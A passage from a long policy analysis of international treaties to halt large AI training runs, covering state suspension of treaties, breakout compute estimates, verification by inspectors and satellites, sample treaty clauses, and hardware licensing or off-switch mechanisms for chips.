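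The other version, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also handles an absent power better. Its agency must answer a request to approve a training run within 30 days or ask for more time, and otherwise the run may proceed, so a boycott would not stop permitted work. The agency also keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation, so a suspending state would learn less about its rivals. But Article XV sets the same exit terms, a 12-month wait and the surrender of chips, so suspending would be just as attractive.

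A majority vote to condemn a state would not force it to open its data centres to inspectors. Iran was still keeping inspectors out of its damaged sites two months after the IAEA's board ruled against it. The United States and China would also be less likely to join a treaty if 13 other governments could outvote them on inspections of their own territory.

### How quickly a suspending state could pass the limit

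Suppose the suspending state has 100,000 H100 chips in one networked site. Each can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that speeds up training. If the chips sustain half that speed, the site performs 10²⁰ operations a second.

- The MIRI limit of 10²⁴ operations takes 10²⁴ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10,000 seconds, or about three hours.
- A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times the limit, takes 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

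The calculation assumes that the chips, code, data and staff are ready on the first day, that breakdowns cause no more delay than the halved speed allows for, and that nobody intervenes. It also uses the draft's counting rule, which counts 8-bit operations in full. If the state had to assemble its chips first, construction would take most of the time.

The next table applies the same rate to the waiting periods in the drafts and in the Vienna Convention.

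| Period | Length | Possible training, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access for a challenge inspection | 24 hours | 9 |
| Acknowledging a complaint | 36 hours | 13 |
| Explaining the conduct | 5 days | 43 |
| Vienna Convention notice, or one chip-register interval | About 90 days | 780 |
| Finke's notice of withdrawal | 4 months | 1,050 |
| MIRI's notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 3,150 |

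A state that gave notice and kept admitting inspectors could not use this time to train, but one that suspended without notice could start training on the first day. Finke's four months is the time an outsider needs to build a data centre. A suspending party would already have one and could finish the 58-day run in half that time.

Passing the limit is less alarming than the three hours may suggest, because by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about four times that number of operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. The 58-day run is more serious because it would use 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold above which President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report their training.

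If the state had access to the strongest models from before the halt, it could also keep improving them instead of training a new one from scratch. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models, which the same site would exceed in about 17 minutes.

The largest risk in a suspension would come from data centres that the state had already declared, because other countries could no longer check the work done there. Small hidden clusters would matter much less. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, but almost 16 years to reach 5 × 10²⁶.

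The other side could respond by starting its own training run. It would be behind by however long it took to notice the violation and decide to respond, which might be weeks if both sides had similar hardware. But its run would end the halt, much as the INF Treaty's missile ban lapsed for both sides in 2019.

### How an AI limit differs from a limit on missiles

An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to find sites of more than about 10,000 chips by their size, heat, substations and power lines. They are less sure about sites of 1,000 and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Satellites would therefore monitor large data centres roughly as they monitor missile silos.

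Observing what a data centre is computing is much harder. The draft lets companies keep running existing models for customers, and from above, a building doing this looks much like one training a new model. Power use, heat and network traffic give some clues. Training needs much faster links between chips than running a model does, but inspectors have to go inside to check the cables or chips.

Russian warheads were also hard to verify, but loading many more than the treaty allowed would have required visible work at many bases. A 58-day training run could take place in one building with no visible change outside. It would be easier to confirm that the chips were powered off, because a large site that uses no power and gives off no heat stands out. If a suspending state agreed to keep its chips off, satellites could do much of the checking.

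During a suspension, other countries would see almost none of the suspending country's AI research. The MIRI draft relies on interviews, auditors inside selected organisations and whistleblowers to check its research ban, and a suspension would stop at least the interviews and audits. Scher and colleagues admit that work on a new kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

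A state that has loaded extra warheads can undo the violation by removing them and inviting inspectors to count what remains. The deletion of a trained model is harder to verify because its owner can copy the file to any number of places. Even if the state deleted the model in front of inspectors, they would not know whether other copies existed. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, a treaty must control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require more intrusive checks. The old verification system might therefore no longer be enough when the state ended its suspension.

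Researchers would also keep the knowledge they gained during a suspension. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After a year of renewed research, a model trained just under the old limit could match one that previously needed three times as many operations. The parties would have to lower the limit to prevent the same level of ability as before.

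Article 72(2) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties not to obstruct a suspended treaty's resumption. Hollis left open whether this forbids a state to build weapons above the treaty's limit, since the state could scrap them when it returned. The case for a strict reading is much stronger for an AI halt treaty, because nobody could confirm that a state had scrapped a model. A state that had validly suspended such a treaty should not train models above the limit, and arguably should keep its chip records and leave seals and cameras in place. A gap in the records of what its chips had done would be at least as hard to fill as the gap in the IAEA's knowledge of Iran's uranium.

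Even on a strict reading, Article 72(2) would forbid the dangerous act but would not require the suspending state to admit inspectors, so other governments could not check whether it was complying. If the suspension were invalid, the duty to admit inspectors would remain in force, but the state would already be refusing them.

### The dispute over a conditional trigger

Under the MIRI and Finke proposals, the limit applies from the start. Under the conditional treaty, a state could argue that the duty to pause had never arisen, so it would not have to claim a suspension.

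Such an argument would be hard to refute. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts generally regard evaluating AI models as an immature science. A small change in a test's wording can change the result. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a worrying score does not prove danger either, since a model that answers questions about biology may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. He recommends tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial takes time, and the state could keep training until the result came in.

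Refusing access might also prevent a finding of unacceptable risk altogether. Under one provision of the proposal, the institutes should be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, while another requires a pause if they "determine" that it does. If a state shuts the institutes out, an untested model has not met the first standard, and the state should not continue. Under the second, the institutes have determined nothing, so the state may go on, and a suspending government would choose that reading.

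The institutes might also have to depend on each other's results. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. The institute best placed to judge a Chinese or American model would then be that country's own. The proposal does not name a body to settle disagreements between institutes.

A fixed limit avoids most of this argument, because it is easier to count operations than to assess risks, but it also stops harmless training runs. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Finke's terms would bring a similar dispute over when to relax the limit. If a state was convinced that the conditions for relaxing it had been met and the others disagreed, that state could suspend the treaty and then refuse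 to extend it after five years.

### Objections to AI arms control

Many specialists doubt that governments would sign any such treaty soon. Scholefield and colleagues cite Klein and Patrick, as well as Roberts and colleagues, who point to rivalry between states, the different approaches of the United States, China and the European Union, and slow negotiations. Both groups would build on existing bodies and voluntary standards. Finke reports that the heads of the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development at the 2026 World Economic Forum but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible.

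Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist, but argue that leaders who understood the risk would find it. They suggest that governments could begin with smaller steps, such as joint declarations and advance notice of large training runs. These voluntary steps would not solve the problem of suspension, because a government could drop a pledge at any time without needing legal grounds.

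Another objection is that the MIRI draft leaves too many chips in existence. A state could break out quickly with hardware it already owned, whereas rebuilding destroyed chips and factories might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues reply that strong verification and the will to enforce the rules would stop rogue states, and that destroying the chips would also end the safe use of existing AI. Their reply is reasonable for a small country that cheats, but much weaker if the United States or China suspends the treaty, because the suspension would remove the verification and nobody could easily enforce the rules by force. Critics who want a longer breakout time therefore have a good point, although destroying the chips would make the treaty far more expensive and so harder to agree on.

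Scholefield and colleagues also cite research by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. Trager and colleagues build on this with a plan for an international body to certify countries that follow AI safety standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A suspending state would then risk losing some of that trade, if the others could remove its certificate without its consent.

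The best defence of a halt treaty is that a government that signed because it feared human extinction would have its own reason to respect the limit without inspectors. The United States and Russia probably came close to respecting New START's limits without inspectors for almost three years, although they had less to fear from a small breach than the parties to an AI halt would.

That defence depends on governments continuing to believe in the danger. Finke expects a state's view of the risks and benefits of AI to change faster than its views in other fields. Finke also assumes that, if states have no technical means of stopping each other's chips, great powers would comply mainly to avoid damage to their reputations. Calling a refusal a suspension may limit that damage, as it seems to have done for Russia in China's eyes.

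The other parties could not tell whether a suspending government still feared superintelligence or had come to think the danger was exaggerated. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The United States could tolerate some doubt about Russia's warheads because a small excess would not have changed the nuclear balance much. If either the United States or China had the same doubt about one of the other's data centres, it would be under much more pressure to start a training run of its own.

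## Treaty wording that would close the gap

Negotiators can specify in the treaty what a refusal to admit inspectors means and how the other parties may respond, though they cannot guarantee that a government will keep admitting them. The sample clauses below do not come from any published draft. They assume an AI halt treaty that caps the size of training runs, requires each party to declare its large data centres, and opens those sites to inspectors. A negotiated text would need longer definitions.

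### No suspension outside the treaty

> *Illustration.* No Party may suspend this Treaty, or any part of it, except as the Treaty provides. The right to withdraw does not include a right to suspend. The Parties foresee that a Party may go to war, impose sanctions, arm another Party's enemy or join an alliance, and that a State outside the Treaty may overtake them in AI. None of these events is a ground for suspension.

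The sentence on withdrawal would have removed Russia's main legal argument in 2007, that a right to leave the CFE Treaty included a right to suspend it. Only six parties formally disputed that argument.

The parties to a treaty may largely replace Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which covers material breach, with their own rules. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) said that the article does not prejudice any treaty provision that applies in the event of a breach. Article 60(4) of the adopted Convention keeps that sentence word for word, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987). Negotiators can therefore replace unanimity with a majority, set deadlines or protect some duties from suspension. They would be unwise to give up every response to a breach. The International Law Commission thought it unfair that a state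 could break a treaty and still enforce it against the state it had injured.

Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, has no matching sentence. Lawyers once explained the doctrine as an unspoken condition in every perpetual treaty, a condition that the parties could presumably have removed by saying so. The International Law Commission rejected that theory and called the doctrine an objective rule of law based on equity and justice. It is less clear that parties can waive such a rule in advance, although the Convention does not expressly forbid it.

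The list of foreseen events avoids the problem, because Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee. It would have helped in 2023 if New START's negotiators had thought in 2010 to include military aid to the other side's enemy. It would have helped less in 2007, since nobody drafting the CFE Treaty in 1990 was likely to list Poland's entry into NATO. A party could also argue that any event missing from the list was unforeseen.

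Two older disputes suggest a further safeguard. When China denounced an 1865 treaty with Belgium, Belgium replied that China should first have sought a revision through the League of Nations. In the *Free Zones* case, France pleaded changed circumstances against Switzerland, and the Permanent Court of International Justice accepted the Swiss argument that France had waited too long. A treaty could address both objections by requiring a party to raise any change of circumstances with the standing commission within, say, 60 days. Russia could not have met that requirement in 2023 because it was boycotting the commission.

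The treaty should spell out these rules instead of referring to the Vienna Convention, to which the United States is not a party. It should also cover countermeasures, or a government could stop performing its obligations and call this a countermeasure.

A complete bar leaves a state in real difficulty with no lawful relief short of withdrawal. The International Law Commission kept the doctrine of changed circumstances partly because a state without relief "might ultimately be driven to take action outside the law". A treaty with a complete bar therefore needs a workable exit and some lawful way to pause.

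### Treating a refusal as notice of withdrawal

> *Illustration.* If a Party refuses an inspection or withholds required data for ten days after a written demand, the other Parties may decide that it has given notice of withdrawal. Its exit duties begin on the day of that decision. The training cap binds it until it has completed those duties.

The nearest rule in general law is Article 60(2)(a), which lets all the other parties, acting together, end a treaty between themselves and a state in material breach. Deemed withdrawal adds a deadline and exit duties. The published drafts already attach such duties to a voluntary exit, including removing or disabling large chip clusters. The If Anyone Builds It draft also leaves a state open to protective actions, such as sabotage of its data centres, after it leaves.

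Under this clause, Russia could have remained a CFE party in name for about five months after its suspension began, instead of 16 years. A demand on 12 December 2007, the day the suspension began, followed by ten days' grace and the treaty's 150 days' notice, would have ended Russia's membership on 20 May 2008. The NATO allies would have avoided more than three years of sending data to a state that sent none.

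The result under New START is less attractive. Russia exempted all its sites from inspection in August 2022. With ten days' grace and the treaty's three months' notice, New START would have ended around 19 November, shortly before its commission was due to meet in Cairo. The United States would have lost more than three years in which Russia, by the American estimate, probably stayed at or near the limits.

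That is why the model clause says that the other parties "may" decide. But leaving them a choice can also lead to delay, as it did when the allies kept postponing a response to Russia. A middle course would make the notice automatic unless a majority of the other parties postponed it for 30 days at a time, so governments would have to vote to keep a defaulter in the treaty.

A state that turns away inspectors is unlikely to hand over its chips, so the exit duties would mostly change what others do. They could stop selling it hardware, stop sharing data with it, and plan for its absence. In ten days, a site with 100,000 H100 chips could reach 86 times the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so the duty to switch off unmonitored chips should begin as soon as a state refuses inspection.

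### A lawful pause that keeps the training cap

For example, the treaty could let a Party suspend inspections at a named data centre if an armed attack makes visits unsafe. The Party would have to give notice at once, state its evidence and name the day on which inspections will resume, no more than 60 days later. The other Parties could agree to extend the suspension. The training cap, the chip register, remote monitoring and every other duty would continue, and the chips at that site would have to stay switched off until inspectors return.

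The closest precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and aircraft carriers. Article XXII let a power suspend its obligations during a war that "in its opinion" affected its naval defence (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The power had to notify the others that the emergency required a suspension, but did not have to wait or submit its reasons to anyone.

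Only two articles stayed in force during such a suspension. Article XIII forbade a power to turn ships marked for scrapping back into warships, and Article XVII forbade it to take over warships that its yards were building for other countries. A power at war was otherwise free to build beyond its tonnage limits.

The 1922 clause is a good model for a suspension clause. It let a power suspend only because of war and only while hostilities lasted, named the duties that continued, and required a conference when the war ended. The remaining powers had to consult about temporary changes to the treaty among themselves. If they could not agree, any of them could suspend too, so one power's war could have led to all five suspending. An AI halt treaty should not let the other parties suspend the cap in this way.

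Keeping the cap in wartime would require more of governments than the 1922 naval treaty did, at a time when better AI might be most useful to them. The best argument for it is Article XIII of that treaty, which barred governments from using a war to reverse disarmament they had already carried out. That reasoning applies more strongly to AI, because training a model above the cap would be harder to undo than enlarging a fleet.

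Such a clause would not have helped Russia in 2007, because its complaints concerned NATO's size. Article XXI of the naval treaty suits that dispute better, because it entitled any power to a conference if changed circumstances materially affected its naval security. Russia got a similar conference in June 2007, but it failed.

In 2023 the clause would have addressed Russia's strongest argument, that Ukraine was attacking the bases Americans wanted to inspect. Russia could have closed those bases for 60 days at a time while still sending data and notifications and attending the commission. It would probably have refused, because it also wanted the United States to change its policy on Ukraine. But it could not have cited the safety of a few bases as a reason for suspending the whole treaty.

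Some negotiators might want to deny the pause to a state that started the war, much as Article 62 bars a party from relying on its own breach, but the parties would then have to agree on who the aggressor was. If the chips at closed sites stay off, an aggressor would gain little from the pause, so the parties can avoid that dispute.

Pauses also tend to last, as the pandemic pause in New START inspections did, so the model clause requires the other parties to agree to any extension.

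### Exemptions limited to one site and one date

> *Illustration.* A Party may postpone an inspection at a named data centre for up to 14 days if it states the physical condition that prevents the visit. Exempt sites may not hold more than a tenth of the Party's declared chips, but a Party may always exempt one site. The chips at an exempt site must stay switched off.

Russia's exemption of all its nuclear sites in August 2022 would have been plainly invalid under the model clause because it named neither a place nor a condition. The clause would have made no difference in 2007, when Russia openly stopped all inspections.

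The power-off rule gives a site's owner a reason not to falsely report a flood. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000, so a site with 100,000 of them holds some $3.1 billion of hardware. If the chips have a useful life of four years, switching them off for two weeks wastes about $30 million of that value.

The clause's main drawback is that the company that owns the chips would bear the loss even after a real fire or epidemic, and a manager might let inspectors into an unsafe building to avoid it. A fund that compensated owners after a confirmed emergency would reduce this pressure, but it would also make false claims less expensive.

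### A vote without the accused party

> *Illustration.* A Party that refuses verification may speak on the matter but may not vote. Three quarters of the other Parties decide.

Article 60 already leaves the defaulting state out of a collective decision to suspend or end a treaty, but it requires all the others to agree. Under the CFE Treaty, Belarus could have blocked such a decision on Russia's behalf. A three-quarters rule would have prevented this, but three quarters of the 29 other parties, rounded up, is 22, exactly the number of NATO members in the treaty. NATO members could have passed the decision without any outside votes, and Russia would have called it a NATO verdict.

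The clause adds nothing to a two-party treaty. If Russia had been unable to vote on New START, the United States would have decided alone, as it did anyway. The same would be true of the council of the United States and China that Scher and colleagues propose.

Such a council would need an outsider to decide whether inspectors had been able to complete their visit. Each power could name one member of a panel, and those two could choose a third. The UN Secretary-General could fill any seat that a boycotting power left empty. Great powers dislike letting outsiders judge their conduct, but the panel would decide only that question, not whether a model is dangerous or a war is just. The Vienna Convention allows a treaty to set up such a panel, because the procedure in Article 65 does not displace dispute-settlement rules that already bind the parties.

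### Replies agreed in advance

> *Illustration.* While a Party refuses verification, the other Parties may take the following steps in order. They must reverse each step within three days after that Party returns to compliance. No step releases any Party from the training cap.

| Time after the demand | What the others may do | How they reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Withhold the same kind of data | Send the missing data |
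| 3 days | Refuse the party's inspectors and stop sending it reports on other sites | Readmit the inspectors and send the reports |
| 7 days | Stop selling it AI chips, spare parts and chip-making equipment | Resume sales |
| 10 days | Decide that it has given notice of withdrawal | Cancel the notice before the exit takes effect |

The best precedent is the American measures of 2023, which mirrored Russia's refusals without abandoning the treaty's limits. But the United States was slow to begin some of them, and the NATO allies were even slower to respond under the CFE Treaty. An agreed schedule of responses would have let both act within days, without having to show that each step was a lawful countermeasure.

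Withholding data did not bring Russia back, because Russia valued the data too little. In the invented figures comparing suspension with performance of the treaty, a suspending state still came out one point ahead after losing the other side's data. Losing trade worth more than one point would reverse that while leaving the cap in place, so the ban on chip sales is the step most likely to matter. The ban would have little effect on a state that makes its own chips or already cannot buy foreign ones.

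With a published schedule, a government can also see the consequences of a refusal in advance, and some governments may decide to accept them. The timetable is short enough that a broken data link could start it, which is one reason to require a written demand and to leave each step optional.

The harder problem is that a law-abiding party must keep to the cap while its rival may be exceeding it. The International Law Commission had disarmament treaties in mind when it allowed any party to suspend a treaty on its own after a breach that changes every party's position. It reasoned that the party might otherwise be unable to protect itself from a state that was arming. A government that feared losing an AI race would be reluctant to give up that right. The treaty could restore it only when the panel finds that a site closed to inspectors is drawing enough power to run its chips.

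### National laws on the same terms

> *Illustration.* Before it joins, each Party adopts a law that lets its government stop performing this Treaty only on the grounds and for the periods that the Treaty allows. The law also requires the operator of a declared data centre to switch off the centre's chips, without waiting for an order, if inspectors cannot enter.

By contrast, Russian law in 2007 let Putin suspend the CFE Treaty by decree but not end it. A law with the model terms would have made his decree illegal in Russia, but it probably would not have stopped him, because the Duma backed the suspension unanimously and could have changed the law.

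The clause would have more effect in countries where courts can overrule the government. Elsewhere, the operator's duty could still have some effect if private companies run the data centres, because a government that wanted to keep chips on would have to order managers to break the law, and more people would know about it. A government would not face this obstacle at a site run by its own army.

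This wording would delay the treaty's start, because governments would have to pass detailed legislation before the treaty could bind them. A legislature that approves a treaty may still refuse to limit its own executive, and a later legislature could repeal the law, leaving only the international duty.

### Chips that stop when monitoring stops

The clauses above rely on someone deciding to obey or to respond. Another approach is to build the response into the hardware, so that chips stop working unless other parties keep approving their use.

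> *Illustration.* A covered chip runs only while it holds a valid licence. A licence lasts seven days and needs the approval of both inspecting Parties. A Party may withhold approval only if its inspectors could not complete their checks.

This idea is usually called *offline licensing*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a regulator that licenses each chip for a period or an amount of computing, and renews the licence if the owner meets set conditions, such as providing memory records that match the declared work. If a state suspended the treaty, inspectors could not finish their checks, nobody would sign the next licence, and the chips would stop within a week, without a vote or an accusation.

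A weekly licence still leaves a gap, because in seven days a site with 100,000 H100 chips could perform 60 times as many operations as the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. To keep the site under that limit, a licence would have to expire about every three hours. A licence for a fixed number of operations does no better, because serving customers also uses operations.

Licences therefore need to be combined with other controls. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes one option, *fixed set*, which restricts the connections between chips so that they cannot form a large cluster. The other is *workload approval*, in which a regulator approves each job before it runs. This would close the gap almost completely, but the regulator would have to see at least something of every job, including commercial and military ones.

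#### Mutual off-switches

In a stronger version, each power would hold a key that the other's chips need. Finke describes proposals of this kind, in which any party could stop AI development by withholding its key. He hopes for such a system but analyzes the harder case, in which it does not exist.

A mutual off-switch would shift the burden of a suspension onto the state that suspends. In 2023 Russia could stop inspections at once, and the United States had to look for a response. With an off-switch, a state that barred inspectors would lose its computing power unless it could bypass the switch.

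A government could misuse the switch. Hospitals, banks and armies may depend on AI systems that the treaty allows, and a rival could threaten to cut them off during a trade dispute or a war. A hacker who stole the key could do the same. The model licence allows the switch to be used only after a failed inspection, but the key holder alone would decide whether an inspection had failed unless the independent panel also had to agree.

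Capacity could also fall in stages, with each missed approval switching off, for example, a quarter of the chips. Operators could then keep essential services running for several weeks while the governments talked. But three quarters of the chips would still be available for training in the first week, so the links between chips at the closed site would have to be switched off first.

#### Siting in third countries

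A treaty could also require the two powers to put their largest clusters in a third country. The host would admit the inspectors, so neither power could bar them by itself, and the host could cut the electricity if the owner's staff kept them out. Because the clusters would already be abroad, the other parties would not have to enforce the drafts' exit duties against a departing state.

Foreign siting would also give the host country great leverage. A small country holding billions of dollars' worth of American or Chinese chips could seize them, give in to pressure from one side or stop cooperating, and it would become a target in a war. Neither power would willingly run military or intelligence systems there. Foreign siting is therefore more plausible for clusters that do permitted training near the cap than for all of a country's AI computing. The larger domestic sites would have to be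 monitored in some other way.

### What a treaty could use in 2026

The methods that already work are mostly old, including human inspectors, registers, seals, cameras and satellite images. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips and develop tamper-resistant controls on them later.

The designs for chips that enforce rules centre on *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs. These would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small second processor that monitors its instructions and data and blocks forbidden work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) called flexHEGs "conceptual". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (July 2025) cites an estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work. Even if that work had begun the same month, prototypes would not have been ready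 before early 2027, and both powers would then have to test them and fit them to chips already in use.

A secure processor attached beside the chip may be ready sooner than redesigned chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that designing one such processor that both sides trust is probably much easier than redesigning every high-performance chip to the same standard.

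| Method | State of development | If the host bars inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Usable now | Ends at once |
| Seals and cameras | Usable now | Host can remove them, but the gap shows |
| Satellite checks that large sites are off | Usable now | Continues |
| Licence device beside the chip | Design in 2025 | Chips stop when the licence expires |
| Licence control inside the chip | Design in 2025, needs new chips | Chips stop when the licence expires |
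| Clusters in a third country | Needs new sites and a willing host | Host can cut the power |

The parties would also have to agree on definitions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists open questions, including which chips count as relevant to AI, whether consumer graphics cards need an exception and what counts as a data centre. It leaves the answers to the body that would run the system, because they depend on its goals and on the technology of the time.

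A treaty signed in 2026 should therefore not depend on a lock that nobody has shown to work. It could require unmonitored chips to be off, use satellites to check the larger sites, and add licences once engineers from both powers had approved a device. In the interim, each side could put a seal on the power switch. Broken seals would prove a violation, but they would not prevent one because the host could break them in minutes.

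### Strict clauses and reluctant governments

Strict rules can keep states out of a treaty or drive them from it. Finke argues that a party is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, and that fewer restrictions are enough to provoke a violation if nobody can physically stop its chips. He considers preserving sovereignty more important than making it easy to verify that the conditions for relaxing the limit have been met. He also thinks governments would accept more intrusion if they believed more strongly in the danger, as they did when they admitted nuclear inspectors under the NPT.

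Loose rules on suspension have a worse record than strict ones, although few arms treaties have tried strict rules. The clearest examples are Russia's CFE suspension and Iran's law on inspections, neither of which had an end date.

The invented figures from the comparison of suspension and withdrawal can show what a lawful pause adds. The state values the limits on the other side at 4, and receiving the other side's data and inspecting its sites at 1. The burden of the state's own duties is 4, of which 3.5 comes from the limits and 0.5 from admitting inspectors. Suppose attacks on the state's sites then raise the burden of admitting inspectors to 3.5.

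| The state's choice | In peacetime | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Perform everything | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 7 = −2 |
| Pause inspections lawfully, keep the limits | 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 | 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 |
| Suspend unlawfully, and the others drop the treaty | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Withdraw | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

A state under attack does best to withdraw if the treaty bans every pause, but to stay and keep to the limits if the treaty allows a lawful one. A state at peace has no reason to pause, because it would give up the other side's inspections, worth 1, to save 0.5.

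A government would make a similar calculation before signing. If *q* is the chance that it will one day be under attack, and staying outside the treaty is worth 0, then the strict treaty is worth (1 − *q*) − *q*, or 1 − 2*q*. A government that thinks an attack is more likely than not will therefore stay out. With a lawful pause, the treaty is worth 1 − 0.5*q*, which is positive however likely an attack is.

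A state could also abuse the pause. By these figures, it would gain most by secretly exceeding the limits while inspectors were away, since it would avoid the 3.5-point loss from the limits and gain 4 points. Without the duty to keep chips switched off at closed sites, a lawful pause would mainly help states that cheat. The duty prevents such cheating because satellites can check whether the chips are off at large sites.

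The notice period matters as much. Finke's four months' notice is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010. A government is more likely to accept a ban on improvised suspensions if it can leave in four months and keep its chips than if it must wait a year and give them up. But a state that keeps its chips can start training as soon as it is out. Negotiators would have to choose between strict exit terms that few states would accept and easier terms that protect the other states less.

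Harsh exit terms make sense for a coalition that already fears superintelligence enough to give up chips. For a first treaty between governments that are less sure, the site-specific pause, the power-off rule and a short notice period seem better. Automatic withdrawal is the riskiest addition, because it can end a treaty whose limits both sides still observe.

### Whether wording can bind a great power

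The United States, China and Russia can each ignore any clause they have signed, and no outside authority will enforce it at their data centres. Costlow argues that arms control formally endorses political decisions that governments have already made. He points out that the naval limits of 1922 matched the existing political direction in the United States, Britain and Japan. In 1919 the British government had told its armed forces to plan as if the empire would fight no great war for ten years.

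A better definition of suspension in a treaty will not stop a government that has decided to build superintelligence. Official findings against a suspension have had little effect either. Ukraine, for example, went on using mines after the Mine Ban Treaty's parties rejected its suspension.

But great powers do pay attention to a treaty's procedures, even when they are abandoning its obligations. Russia followed the CFE Treaty's withdrawal procedure in 2007 even though it was only suspending the treaty, and the United States left the INF Treaty by formal notice in 2019. New START had no rules on suspension for Russia to follow or openly break, and Russia announced and carried out its suspension within a week.

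Clear wording also helps the other parties decide what to do when inspectors are turned away. An agreed clause would have given the NATO allies a date, a list of permitted replies and less to argue about among themselves, first over Russia and later over Belarus.

Chips with locks that stop them automatically depend least on a government's continued goodwill, because the government would have to break the locks to keep training AI. The government would still have to agree at the start to install the locks on its own chips and let a rival hold a key.
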